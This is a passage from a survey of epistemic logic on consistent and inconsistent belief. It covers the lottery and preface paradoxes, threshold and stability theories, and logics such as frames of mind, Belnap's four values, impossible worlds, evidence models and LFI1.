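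I think the best answer to the argument from truth is that, although inconsistent beliefs guarantee an error, so few errors may be worth accepting for the truths that come with them.

Easwaran calls a set of beliefs strongly coherent if no alternative set scores at least as well in every possible case and better in some. If every possible case has nonzero probability, the beliefs that pass a probability threshold are strongly coherent. They have the highest expected score, so no alternative can score at least as well in every case and better in some, since its expected score would then be higher.

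Strong coherence also requires Ann to believe whatever follows from any single belief. Suppose she believes that it is raining but doesn't believe that it is raining or snowing. If she believed the weaker statement instead of the stronger, her score would be better when it snows and unchanged when it rains or is dry. The accuracy argument therefore supports much the same principles as van Eijck and Renne's logic.

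These principles also allow the committee's majority beliefs that the candidate could teach, that the candidate could do research, and that the candidate could not do both. If we treat the three members' opinions as three equally likely cases, each of these beliefs is true in two cases, so it has probability 2/3. In *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, Briggs, Cariani and colleagues propose a new coherence requirement in place of consistency and explain how it avoids the standard paradox of this kind.

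Earlier philosophers such as Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi, who asked what to believe in order to gain truths and avoid errors, did not reach this conclusion. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst explains that they required beliefs to be closed under logic from the start, and argues that accuracy does not support this requirement.

Dorst also lets the threshold vary with the question. Suppose Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people have one each. If asked who will win, most of us would say we think Steve will, although his chance is only 0.48. If asked whether Steve will win or lose, we would say we think he will lose. According to Dorst, "who will win?" has to be answered with a name, which makes a wrong guess less bad and lowers the threshold for statements of the form "x will win".

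Even with a threshold below 1/2, Dorst's theory rules out believing both φ and ¬φ in the same context. It requires that the loss from wrongly believing ¬φ always exceed the gain from rightly believing φ, and the same with φ and ¬φ exchanged. The thresholds for φ and ¬φ then add up to more than 1, and since the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to exactly 1, they cannot both reach their thresholds. This protects D only within a single context. Someone who answers both questions about Steve gives contradictory answers without changing her mind about his chances.

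Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to the whole approach of deriving norms of belief from the value of having true beliefs, on the grounds that it permits implausible trade-offs, as deriving what is right from what is good does in ethics. Accepting one certain error for the sake of several truths is such a trade-off. But the lottery is a mild case, since each belief is also well supported on its own.

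Daoust raises a different difficulty. If one state is worse than another in every possible case, one ought to avoid the worse state, but it doesn't follow that one ought to be in any particular better state, or in every state that is also consistent. So the accuracy argument against a contradictory pair gives Ann a reason to change her beliefs about the train, but not a reason to be consistent as such. This weaker conclusion is enough for D, which only forbids believing both halves of a contradictory pair.

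### Ways to keep beliefs consistent

The argument from action is harder to answer than the one from truth. Suppose the lottery prize is 100 dollars and each ticket costs one dollar. If Ann treats "ticket 1 will lose" as a fact, she won't buy ticket 1, and by the same reasoning she won't buy any of the other nine. Yet all ten cost 10 dollars and are certain to win her 100. Beliefs that merely pass a threshold are unsafe as premises, because people normally combine their premises. Philosophers who want beliefs to serve as premises therefore have a reason to keep agglomeration, and they need another solution to the puzzles.

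Those who think rational beliefs must be consistent can deny that the author has all the beliefs Makinson describes. Perhaps she believes only that her book probably contains an error. But her evidence for an error is often better than her evidence for many of the individual claims, so it would be odd to believe those claims but not that the book contains an error. Leitgeb proposes instead that an author who publishes a book commits herself only to the truth of most of its claims. This makes her position consistent, but it means she does not quite believe everything she has written. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, keeps both the author's claims and her statement that the book contains an error, but indexes them differently so that they no longer conflict.

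In the 2010s Hannes Leitgeb developed a more general solution, the stability theory, which allows belief without certainty and still guarantees consistency. A set of worlds is stable if its probability would stay above 1/2 whatever the agent learned, unless she learned something that ruled out every world in the set. She believes whatever is true in every world of the smallest stable set.

When there are finitely many worlds, each with nonzero probability, a set is stable exactly when each world in it is more likely than all the worlds outside it put together. This is because the worst thing the agent could learn is that the actual world is either the least likely one in the set or one of those outside it.

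In an example from van Eijck and Renne, horses 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of winning a race. The set in which horse 1 or horse 2 wins is stable, because 1/3 is greater than 1/6. The set in which horse 1 wins is not, because 1/2 is not greater than 1/3 + 1/6. Ann therefore believes that horse 3 will lose and has no opinion about which of the other two will win. If she instead believed everything with a probability above 1/2, she would also believe that horse 2 will lose, but not that horses 2 and 3 will both lose.

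The agent believes whatever is true throughout one non-empty set of worlds, so agglomeration and D both hold, as in KD45. A smallest stable set always exists because, of any two stable sets, one contains the other. If neither did, each would have a world that the other lacked, and each of these two worlds would have to be more likely than the other, which is impossible.

In a fair lottery, every possible winner is equally likely, so the only stable set contains them all. Ann believes that some ticket will win, but she does not believe that any particular ticket will lose, even if there are a million tickets.

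The main difficulty is that Ann's beliefs depend on how finely she divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone also tosses a fair coin before the horse race. Each world splits into two, and each world where horse 2 wins now has probability 1/6. That is no longer greater than the total probability that horse 3 wins, so Ann stops believing that horse 3 will lose, though the coin has nothing to do with the race. Conversely, if she considers only whether ticket 1 wins or loses, she can believe that it will lose. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on context in this way. Ann's beliefs are consistent under each division, but not necessarily across divisions.

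One could also identify belief with certainty, or probability 1. If φ and ψ both have probability 1, so does their conjunction, and therefore agglomeration holds. In a finite model, the accessible worlds are those with positive probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so at least one world is accessible, which makes the accessibility relation serial. The lottery paradox doesn't arise because Ann isn't certain that ticket 1 will lose, and the preface paradox doesn't arise because the author isn't certain of every claim.

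Dorst argues that being sure can play the role many philosophers wanted belief to play, even though certainty seems far too strong for ordinary belief. Being sure is consistent and closed under logic, it rules out the alternatives, as Hintikka thought belief does, and it supplies safe premises. Dorst builds on proposals by Clarke and Greco that what a person is certain of varies with context. For example, an author may take the claims of chapter two for granted while writing chapter three, then stop doing so when she writes the preface.

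For ordinary belief, Dorst defends the threshold view with evidence from language. It sounds wrong to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is", and natural to say of a friend's lottery ticket that you think it will lose. If "think" and "believe" mean the same, as Dorst holds, belief doesn't require certainty or even much more than a good chance of being right.

This suggests that part of the dispute is about which state "belief" refers to. KD45 fits being sure of something, while van Eijck and Renne's logic fits thinking that it is true. Both logics include both forms of D, but only KD45 includes agglomeration. The paradoxes are therefore a much stronger argument against combining beliefs freely than against the rule that nobody should believe both a statement and its negation.

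### Believing that some of one's beliefs are false

Makinson also gives a less specific version of the preface paradox, in which a philosopher says that some of her present philosophical beliefs will turn out to be wrong, without saying which. Steinsvold's two alternative semantics for KD45 allow an agent to be modest in this way.

In the topological one, as Dekker presents it, there are infinitely many worlds, and the agent believes whatever is true at all but finitely many of them. It works like a lottery with infinitely many tickets. She believes of each world that it is not the actual one, since this is false only at that world. One of these beliefs is false whichever world is actual, so she also believes that one of them is false.

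D still holds, because φ and ¬φ cannot both be true at all but finitely many worlds. Agglomeration also holds, because if φ and ψ each fail at only finitely many worlds, so does their conjunction. Any finite number of her beliefs are therefore consistent, but her infinitely many beliefs cannot all be true together.

Dekker's system derives the modest belief from an axiom stating that, for any formula φ, there is a false proposition that the agent believes to be equivalent to φ. If φ is a tautology, she believes it, so she also believes the false proposition. It is therefore a theorem that she has a false belief, and by necessitation she believes this theorem. The axiom seems stronger than modesty requires, since it guarantees that every agent has a false belief. She is also still conceited in Smullyan's sense, since she trusts each of her beliefs individually, even though she believes that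 one of them is false.

This does not help Makinson's author, because a book contains only finitely many claims. If she believes each of them, then by agglomeration she still believes that they are all true, so by D she cannot believe the preface. An agent in this logic can believe that she is mistaken somewhere, but she cannot believe that any particular finite list of her beliefs contains a mistake.

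## Logics of inconsistent belief

In the standard models, an agent with one contradictory pair of beliefs believes everything. Logicians have changed the models in several ways to prevent this, and one example is enough to compare them. Ann works in a windowless basement. Carol phones to say that it is raining (p), Dan phones to say that it isn't (¬p), and Ann believes them both. She also believes that the shop is open (q), and she has no view on whether the bus is running (r). A logic that describes her beliefs correctly should make B_a p, B_a ¬p and B_a q true, and B_a r false.

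The standard logics rule this out because they combine agglomeration with classical consequence. A logic can give up agglomeration or replace classical consequence with a weaker relation. It can also model Ann as not believing everything she hears, so that only her evidence is contradictory.

### Frames of mind

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, give up agglomeration. They treat an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict each other. In the 1988 journal version by Fagin and Halpern, an agent has one or more frames of mind at each world, and each frame is a non-empty set of worlds. The truth clause is:

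B_a φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in at least one of a's frames at w.

Ann has two frames. One contains the worlds where it is raining and the shop is open, and the other contains the worlds where it is dry and the shop is open. She therefore believes that it is raining (p), that it is not raining (¬p) and that the shop is open (q). She also believes p ∧ q and ¬p ∧ q, but not p ∧ ¬p, which is true at no world. She does not believe that the bus is running (r), because it is running at only some of the worlds in each frame.

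Necessitation still holds, since a theorem is true throughout any frame. Ann also believes whatever follows from any one of her beliefs. K fails, as the example shows. In the frame where it is dry, "if it is raining, the bus is running" is true because its "if" part is false. So Ann believes p → r in one frame and p in the other, but she believes r in neither. The pair form of D also fails, but ¬B_a ⊥ is a theorem because no frame is empty.

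The logic has a second operator for implicit belief, which pools the frames. Ann's two frames have no world in common, so she implicitly believes everything, just as Carol and Dan do as a group when they pool their beliefs.

Now suppose that Bob has heard about the two phone calls. He can believe that Ann believes p and that she believes ¬p, without thinking that she believes r and without having any view on the weather himself. KD45_n could not represent this kind of suspicion, and K45_n could represent it only if Bob believed that Ann believes everything. However, because ¬B_a(p ∧ ¬p) is a theorem, Bob must still believe that Ann keeps the contradiction in separate frames. He cannot think that she accepts any contradiction outright, as Graham Priest accepts a few.

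Ann need not notice that she has contradictory beliefs. Suppose that at every world in a frame, that frame is the only one she has. Then in each frame she believes that she has no contradictory beliefs, while Bob can know that she does.

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski had a similar idea in 1948. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch describe his "discussive logic" as the first system built to deal with theories that contain a contradiction but not every statement. It formalises discussions in which participants contradict each other but not themselves.

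In *The Logic of Inconsistency* (1980), Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom allow a sentence and its negation to be true in the same world. They build such non-standard worlds from ordinary ones by two operations. A sentence is true in the superposition of two worlds exactly when it is true in at least one of them, and true in their schematisation exactly when it is true in both. If p is "it is raining" and we superpose a rainy world and a dry one, p and ¬p are both true in the result, but p ∧ ¬p is not, since it is true in neither of the original worlds.

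We can describe Ann's case in these terms by schematising all the worlds in each of her frames and then superposing the two results. A sentence about the weather, the shop or the bus is true in the resulting world exactly when it is true in every world of at least one frame. This inconsistent world is now the only one accessible to Ann, and her beliefs about these facts are unchanged. So for a single agent and plain facts, the choice between the two systems doesn't affect what she believes or which principles hold.

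It does matter what one thinks worlds are. Fagin and Halpern need only ordinary worlds, because they place the contradiction in how Ann's mind is organised. Rescher and Brandom are willing to consider that reality itself might be inconsistent, which is a lot to accept just to explain Ann's beliefs.

### What a computer has been told

The other main approach lets Ann believe p ∧ ¬p and stops her from inferring r. Nuel Belnap worked out the basic logic in the 1970s for a computer that answers questions from several informants, any of whom may be wrong. For each atom, the computer records whether anyone has told it that the atom is true and whether anyone has told it that the atom is false. There are four possibilities:

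| Value | Told true? | Told false? | Answer to a question | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No | Yes | q |
| False | No | Yes | No | – |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes and no | p |
| None | No | No | I don't know | r |

Negation swaps "told true" and "told false", so ¬p also has the value Both. A conjunction counts as told true if both its parts do, and as told false if at least one part does. A disjunction counts as told true if at least one part does, and as told false if both do. The computer therefore counts p ∧ ¬p as told true, but it still answers "I don't know" about the bus.

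Some of the answers are odd. The disjunction p ∨ r has the value True rather than Both, because it would count as told false only if p and r had both been denied, and nobody has said anything about r. So the computer gives a plain "yes" to "Is it raining or is the bus running?", although its only evidence is Carol's report, which Dan contradicted.

Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) bases a logic of belief on situations, which can make a sentence true, false, both or neither, as in Belnap's four-valued logic. An agent explicitly believes φ if every situation compatible with her beliefs makes φ true. She implicitly believes whatever is true at all the ordinary possible worlds that fit those situations. Suppose only one situation is compatible with Ann's beliefs, and it makes p both true and false, q only true, and r neither. She explicitly believes p, ¬p, q and p ∧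 ¬p, but not r. No ordinary world fits this situation, so she implicitly believes every sentence.

Agglomeration holds here but necessitation does not. Ann does not believe r ∨ ¬r, since her situation makes neither r nor ¬r true. K also fails if φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ. Ann believes p, and she believes ¬p ∨ r because she believes ¬p, but she does not believe r. Both forms of D fail if ⊥ is defined as p ∧ ¬p.

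Fagin and colleagues show an advantage of such a weak logic, using a close relative of it in which the truth of φ and the truth of ¬φ are independent. Suppose the stored sentences and the query are in conjunctive normal form, meaning that each is a conjunction of clauses and each clause is a disjunction of atoms and negated atoms. The stored sentences then imply the query exactly when every clause of the query contains some stored clause. A program can check this in polynomial time, whereas the same problem in classical logic is as hard as deciding whether a formula is a tautology.

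In Ann's case the stored clauses are p, ¬p and q. The query r contains none of them, so the answer is no. The query q ∨ r contains q, so the answer is yes. If we also store ¬q ∨ s ("if the shop is open, there is bread") and ask about s, the answer is no, even though s follows classically from q and ¬q ∨ s. Fagin and colleagues point out that a "yes" is always correct in classical logic, but a "no" may not be. This guarantee is informative only if the stored sentences are consistent, since every sentence follows classically from inconsistent ones.

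This saving in time is limited to such special cases. The weak logic has no valid formulas, not even φ → φ, because a state can leave every atom neither true nor false. Fagin and colleagues therefore add a stronger "if … then", which is true when the "then" part is true or the "if" part is not. With this connective, the axiom K and the necessitation rule hold again in a new form, and reasoning becomes PSPACE-complete, as hard as in the ordinary logic K for several agents.

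Levesque's logic concerns one agent's beliefs about facts. Fagin and Halpern's 1985 paper extends it to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. Suppose that in every situation Bob considers possible, all the situations Ann considers possible make p both true and false. Bob then believes that Ann believes p ∧ ¬p, and he can also believe that she does not believe r. In the logic of frames, he cannot think of her as accepting the contradiction as a whole.

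### Worlds where logic fails

In 1975 Jaakko Hintikka proposed that an agent who is not a perfect logician may regard some impossible worlds as possible. Veikko Rantala later generalized the idea. In the version that Fagin and colleagues present, a model has possible worlds, where the usual truth clauses hold, and impossible worlds, where any set of sentences may be true. An agent believes a sentence exactly when it is true at every accessible world, possible or impossible. Validity depends only on the possible worlds, because the logician studying the agents knows that the other worlds are impossible.

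Let Ann's only accessible world be one where exactly p, ¬p and q are true. She then believes only those three sentences, so she does not believe p ∧ ¬p, q ∧ q, q ∨ r or any tautology. Agglomeration, necessitation, K and both forms of D can all fail, but restricting the impossible worlds can restore any of them. For example, agglomeration holds if φ ∧ ψ is true at every world where φ and ψ are both true.

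If Bob considers only possible worlds, he can have accurate beliefs about Ann's strange beliefs, because "Ann believes p" is true at a possible world only if p is true at all the worlds accessible to her from it. If he considers an impossible world possible, "Ann believes p" can be true or false there, whatever is true at the worlds accessible to her from it. He might then believe that she believes p ∧ ¬p but not that she believes p, and nothing in the model would explain why.

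A related device is awareness. Fagin and colleagues define an agent's explicit beliefs as the implicit beliefs of which she is aware, and the set of formulas of which she is aware can be any set. This works well for people who fail to draw conclusions because they have never thought of the question, but it does not work for Ann. To believe both p and ¬p implicitly, she has to be at a dead-end world, where she implicitly believes everything, so she explicitly believes every formula of which she is aware. Since she has wondered about the bus, she explicitly believes both that it is running and that it isn't. One could stipulate that "aware" means something narrower, such as "has worked out the answer", but then the list of such formulas alone would determine all her explicit beliefs.

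### Contradictory evidence, consistent belief

Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit introduced evidence models in 2011. Each world has a collection of non-empty sets of worlds, and each set represents one piece of evidence, which may come from a report, an observation or an argument. The collection always includes the set of all worlds. An agent has evidence for φ if φ is true at every world in at least one of these sets. Fagin and Halpern define belief by the same clause, so "has evidence for" obeys the same principles as belief in frames of mind.

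To form beliefs, an agent takes each maximal collection of mutually consistent pieces of evidence and finds the worlds that fit everything in it. She believes what is true at all the worlds she finds this way.

The three atoms p (it is raining), q (the shop is open) and r give eight possible worlds. Ann has one report that it is raining, another that it is dry, and evidence that the shop is open, each of which leaves four worlds. The two reports are inconsistent with each other, but each is consistent with the evidence about the shop. So there are two maximal consistent collections of evidence, one leaving the two rainy worlds with the shop open and the other leaving the two dry ones. The shop is open in all four of these worlds, but it is raining in only two, so Ann believes q and has no view on p, although she has evidence for p and evidence for ¬p.

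Belief in this sense satisfies agglomeration, necessitation and K, and in a finite model it satisfies D. It treats Ann's reports the way cautious distributed belief treats the members of a group. D can fail when Ann has infinitely many pieces of evidence. Suppose that the worlds are the natural numbers and that for each n Ann has evidence that the actual number is at least n. Any finitely many of these pieces are consistent, but no number satisfies them all, so the only maximal collection rules out every world and Ann believes everything. Alexandru Baltag, Nick Bezhanishvili, Aybüke Özgün and Sonja Smets later avoided this with a definition that uses only finite bodies of evidence at a time.

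Bob can believe that Ann has contradictory evidence about the weather but not, at least in finite models, that she has contradictory beliefs, because D holds for her at every world. This restriction is more tolerable than in KD45_n, since Bob can still describe the conflict in her evidence. But it assumes that Ann suspends judgment when she trusts two conflicting reports equally. That is reasonable once she compares the reports, but it is not a good description of a person who repeats Carol's report to one colleague and Dan's to another and never compares them.

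### Cath's two announcements

These systems describe Ann's beliefs after the phone calls. To model the calls themselves, Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch combine the action models of dynamic epistemic logic with LFI1, a three-valued logic, which other logicians designed for databases that become contradictory as they change. They are interested in "provisional" contradictions, which come from faulty instruments, mistakes or lies and which people later resolve. Earlier work had already combined public announcements with Belnap's four values and with Priest's three-valued Logic of Paradox.

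In LFI1 a sentence has the value 1, ½ or 0, and both 1 and ½ count as true. Negation turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and leaves ½ as it is, so a sentence with the value ½ is true together with its negation. The language also has a sentence •φ, "φ is inconsistent", with the value 1 if φ has the value ½ and the value 0 otherwise. Its negation, ∘φ, means that φ is consistent. From φ, ¬φ and ∘φ together everything follows, but from φ and ¬φ alone it doesn't. The value of B_a φ at a world is the lowest value of φ at any world accessible to a. (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch write K for this operator, and mostly study it with the axioms for knowledge.)

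In their example, Anne does not know whether Cath holds the clubs card. Cath says that she does, and then that she doesn't. Anne considers three worlds possible, in which "Cath holds clubs" has the value 1, ½ and 0 respectively.

1. The announcement "I hold clubs" deletes the world where the sentence has the value 0.
2. The announcement "I don't hold clubs" deletes the world where its negation has the value 0, which is the world where the sentence itself has the value 1.
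3. Only the world with the value ½ is left. Anne now believes that Cath holds clubs, that she doesn't, and that the matter is inconsistent.

In ordinary public announcement logic the second announcement could not happen, because the first leaves no world where the second is true. Here Anne is left with one accessible world and does not believe everything. The same happens to Ann if Carol and Dan announce their statements. She then believes p, ¬p, p ∧ ¬p, •p and q, and has no view on r.

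Agglomeration, necessitation and K still hold, provided that "theorem" means a theorem of the new logic and "if … then" means that logic's implication. Surprisingly, D holds too. At the end of Ann's example, B_a p and B_a ¬p both have the value ½. The negation ¬B_a ¬p therefore also has the value ½, which counts as true. So B_a p → ¬B_a ¬p is true even though Ann believes both p and ¬p. D still corresponds to seriality and excludes agents who believe everything, but it no longer excludes agents who believe both a sentence and its negation.

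This has a drawback. If ¬B_a ¬p and B_a ¬p are both true, then Ann believes ¬p and does not believe it. The description of her beliefs is now itself contradictory, and we lose David Armstrong's distinction between believing both p and ¬p and both believing p and not believing p. The contradiction also spreads to other agents. Suppose Bob is sure that it is raining, and Ann's beliefs are as above at the only world he considers possible. Then "Ann believes p" has the value ½ there, so Bob believes that she believes p and also believes that she doesn't, although he has no conflicting information of his own and only knows about hers. Levesque's treatment seems preferable here, because in it a situation either makes "Ann believes p" true or does not. LFI1 can get the same effect with a stronger negation, which gives the value 0 to any sentence with the value 1 or ½.

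Other examples in the paper use the operator • with several agents. After a public statement about the card, Cath privately tells Bill whether the statement was reliable, and Anne sees her telling him. The action model has two actions, with preconditions ∘p and •p, which only Anne cannot tell apart. Bill then knows whether the information conflicts, and Anne knows that he knows, but she does not know whether it conflicts. Later Bill demands to see the card, which is a spade. An action that resets the value of "Cath holds clubs" to 0 at every world makes it common knowledge that she does not hold clubs and that the information about this is now consistent.

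The card never changes, so the values cannot describe it. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch accept this and say that their agents gather information rather than truth. The initial model must also allow for the conflict. If Anne starts with only the worlds whose values are 1 and 0, the second announcement eliminates them all. The paper develops no logic with D for the same reason, since a true announcement can still delete a mistaken agent's only accessible world. Three values prevent explosion only when the agent has allowed for conflicting information. With a plausibility ranking, by contrast, an agent can correct a false belief even if she had not expected to be wrong.

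The resulting logics are decidable, and Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch prove that the axioms for these logics are complete. They also show that the part about public announcements has the same theorems as a system with different axioms that Ongaratto published in 2025.

The table compares the systems. In the row for LFI1, Ann has at least one accessible world.

| System | Agglomeration | Necessitation | K | Pair form of D | ¬B_a ⊥ | Ann's beliefs about the weather |
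|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Everything |
| Frames of mind; superposed worlds | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | p and ¬p separately |
| Levesque's explicit belief | Yes | No | No | No | No | p, ¬p and p ∧ ¬p |
| Impossible worlds | No | No | No | No | No | Any sentences one likes |
| Evidence models (finite) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No view |
| LFI1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it permits the pair | Yes | p, ¬p and p ∧ ¬p |

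### Are such agents too weak to reason?

A person who gets two conflicting reports about the weather can still work out that there is bread if the shop is open. In Levesque's logic, Ann may fail to do this. Let q mean that the shop is open and s that there is bread. Ann may believe q and ¬q ∨ s without believing s, because she may consider possible a situation in which q is both true and false and s is not true. This can happen even if she has received no conflicting reports about the shop.

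One answer is that she loses it only where she allows for a contradiction. Fagin and colleagues prove this for impossible worlds that obey the weak logic described above. If an agent believes φ and φ → ψ, she also believes ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ¬φ), meaning that either ψ is true or φ is contradictory. If she also believes that the atoms in φ are free of contradiction, she believes ψ. So Ann can reason classically about the shop but not about the rain. The operator ∘ serves the same purpose in LFI1, where s follows from q, ¬q ∨ s and ∘q.

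But she needs a reason to believe ∘q, and a report of q does not give her one. After Carol's call and before Dan's, Ann considers possible both worlds where p has the value 1 and worlds where it has the value ½. She believes p but not ∘p, so she cannot yet infer r from p and ¬p ∨ r, even though nobody has contradicted Carol. She can infer r from p and p → r, where → is the logic's own implication. An agent modelled this way is cautious about every report from the start.

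Priest's later "minimally inconsistent" version of the Logic of Paradox makes consistency the default. The agent considers only the worlds with as few contradictory atoms as her information permits. Ann's information forces p to be contradictory but not q, so q is true and not false in all the remaining worlds, and she infers s. She still does not infer r from the conflict about the rain. If someone then tells her that the shop is closed, q becomes contradictory as well and she gives up s. Like people, she can lose conclusions as she gains information.

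The logic of frames is also weak because Ann never combines premises from different frames. If Carol tells her that it is raining, Dan tells her that the match is off if it rains, and she keeps the two reports in separate frames, she does not conclude that the match is off. We can avoid this by combining reports whenever they are consistent, as evidence models do, but that has its own risks. Zhisheng Huang's *Logics for Agents with Bounded Rationality* (1994) discusses a puzzle by W. Schoenmakers in which a judge hears two witnesses and correctly combines their testimony into a conclusion that both would deny.

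Suppose that Carol and Dan both believe that the match is on. Carol believes that it is raining but that rain never stops a match. Dan believes that rain would stop the match, and therefore that it is dry. Carol tells Ann only that it is raining, and Dan tells her only that rain would stop the match. These reports are consistent, and if Ann combines them, she concludes that the match is off. She cannot tell from the reports that Carol and Dan disagree about the weather, but she would have avoided the mistake by keeping the reports separate.

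Huang looked for a method of combining information that never yields a conclusion contradicting the beliefs of everyone involved, and found that only trivial methods meet this condition. Any useful method needs more information about what the informants believe. Huang's logics therefore record who said what separately from what the agent has accepted, so that the agent can give more weight to more credible sources. Belnap's computer discards this record, since the value Both does not identify the informants.

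### Are the worlds too arbitrary to explain anything?

The other objection applies mainly to impossible worlds. If any set of sentences can be the set of truths at some world, then for any list of beliefs there is a model in which Ann has exactly those beliefs. Saying that p and ¬p are true at her accessible world but r is not therefore restates what she believes without explaining why she believes it.

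*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella 2007) compares impossible worlds with three other approaches: listing an agent's beliefs outright, awareness, and algorithms that compute what she knows. In some settings all four can represent every possible state of an agent's beliefs, so nothing about the agent can favour one over another. In other settings, especially when the agent also has probabilities, they differ in what they can represent. The paper also discusses pragmatic reasons for choosing among them, and the choice should rest on those. An approach explains something if it identifies the source of the gaps in an agent's reasoning, as the algorithmic approach does when the algorithm runs out of time.

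Some of the other systems can give an explanation of this kind. Ann's frames of mind correspond to her two informants, and from the frames one can predict that she will believe p ∧ q but not p ∧ ¬p. Levesque's situations obey fixed rules for "and", "or" and "not", so an agent who believes φ and ψ must believe φ ∧ ψ. These predictions could be wrong, which is an advantage over a model that fits anything and a reason to use different systems for different people. Frames fit someone who has never compared the two phone calls, while three or four truth values fit someone like Priest, who has compared the arguments and accepts the contradiction.

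Reichgelt (1989) notes in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, using terms borrowed from Kurt Konolige, that people who would never admit to a contradictory pair of beliefs can still have an inconsistent set of beliefs. Hintikka defended impossible worlds as a way to model hidden inconsistencies of this sort. He wanted worlds that look possible to anyone who examines them only to a limited depth, and he used Rantala's models, in which objects are drawn as if from an urn. The same objects are available at every draw in an ordinary model, but the contents of Rantala's urn may change between draws. A sentence with several quantifiers that is contradictory in ordinary models can then be true. For example, "someone shaves all and only the people who do not shave themselves" can be true if the barber is in the urn at the first draw and gone by the second. Only an agent who keeps track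 of the draws will find the mistake.

These worlds are not arbitrary, because the depth to which an agent examines them determines which contradictions she can believe. However, they do not help with Ann's case. "And" and "not" have their ordinary clauses at each draw, so no urn model makes both p and ¬p true.
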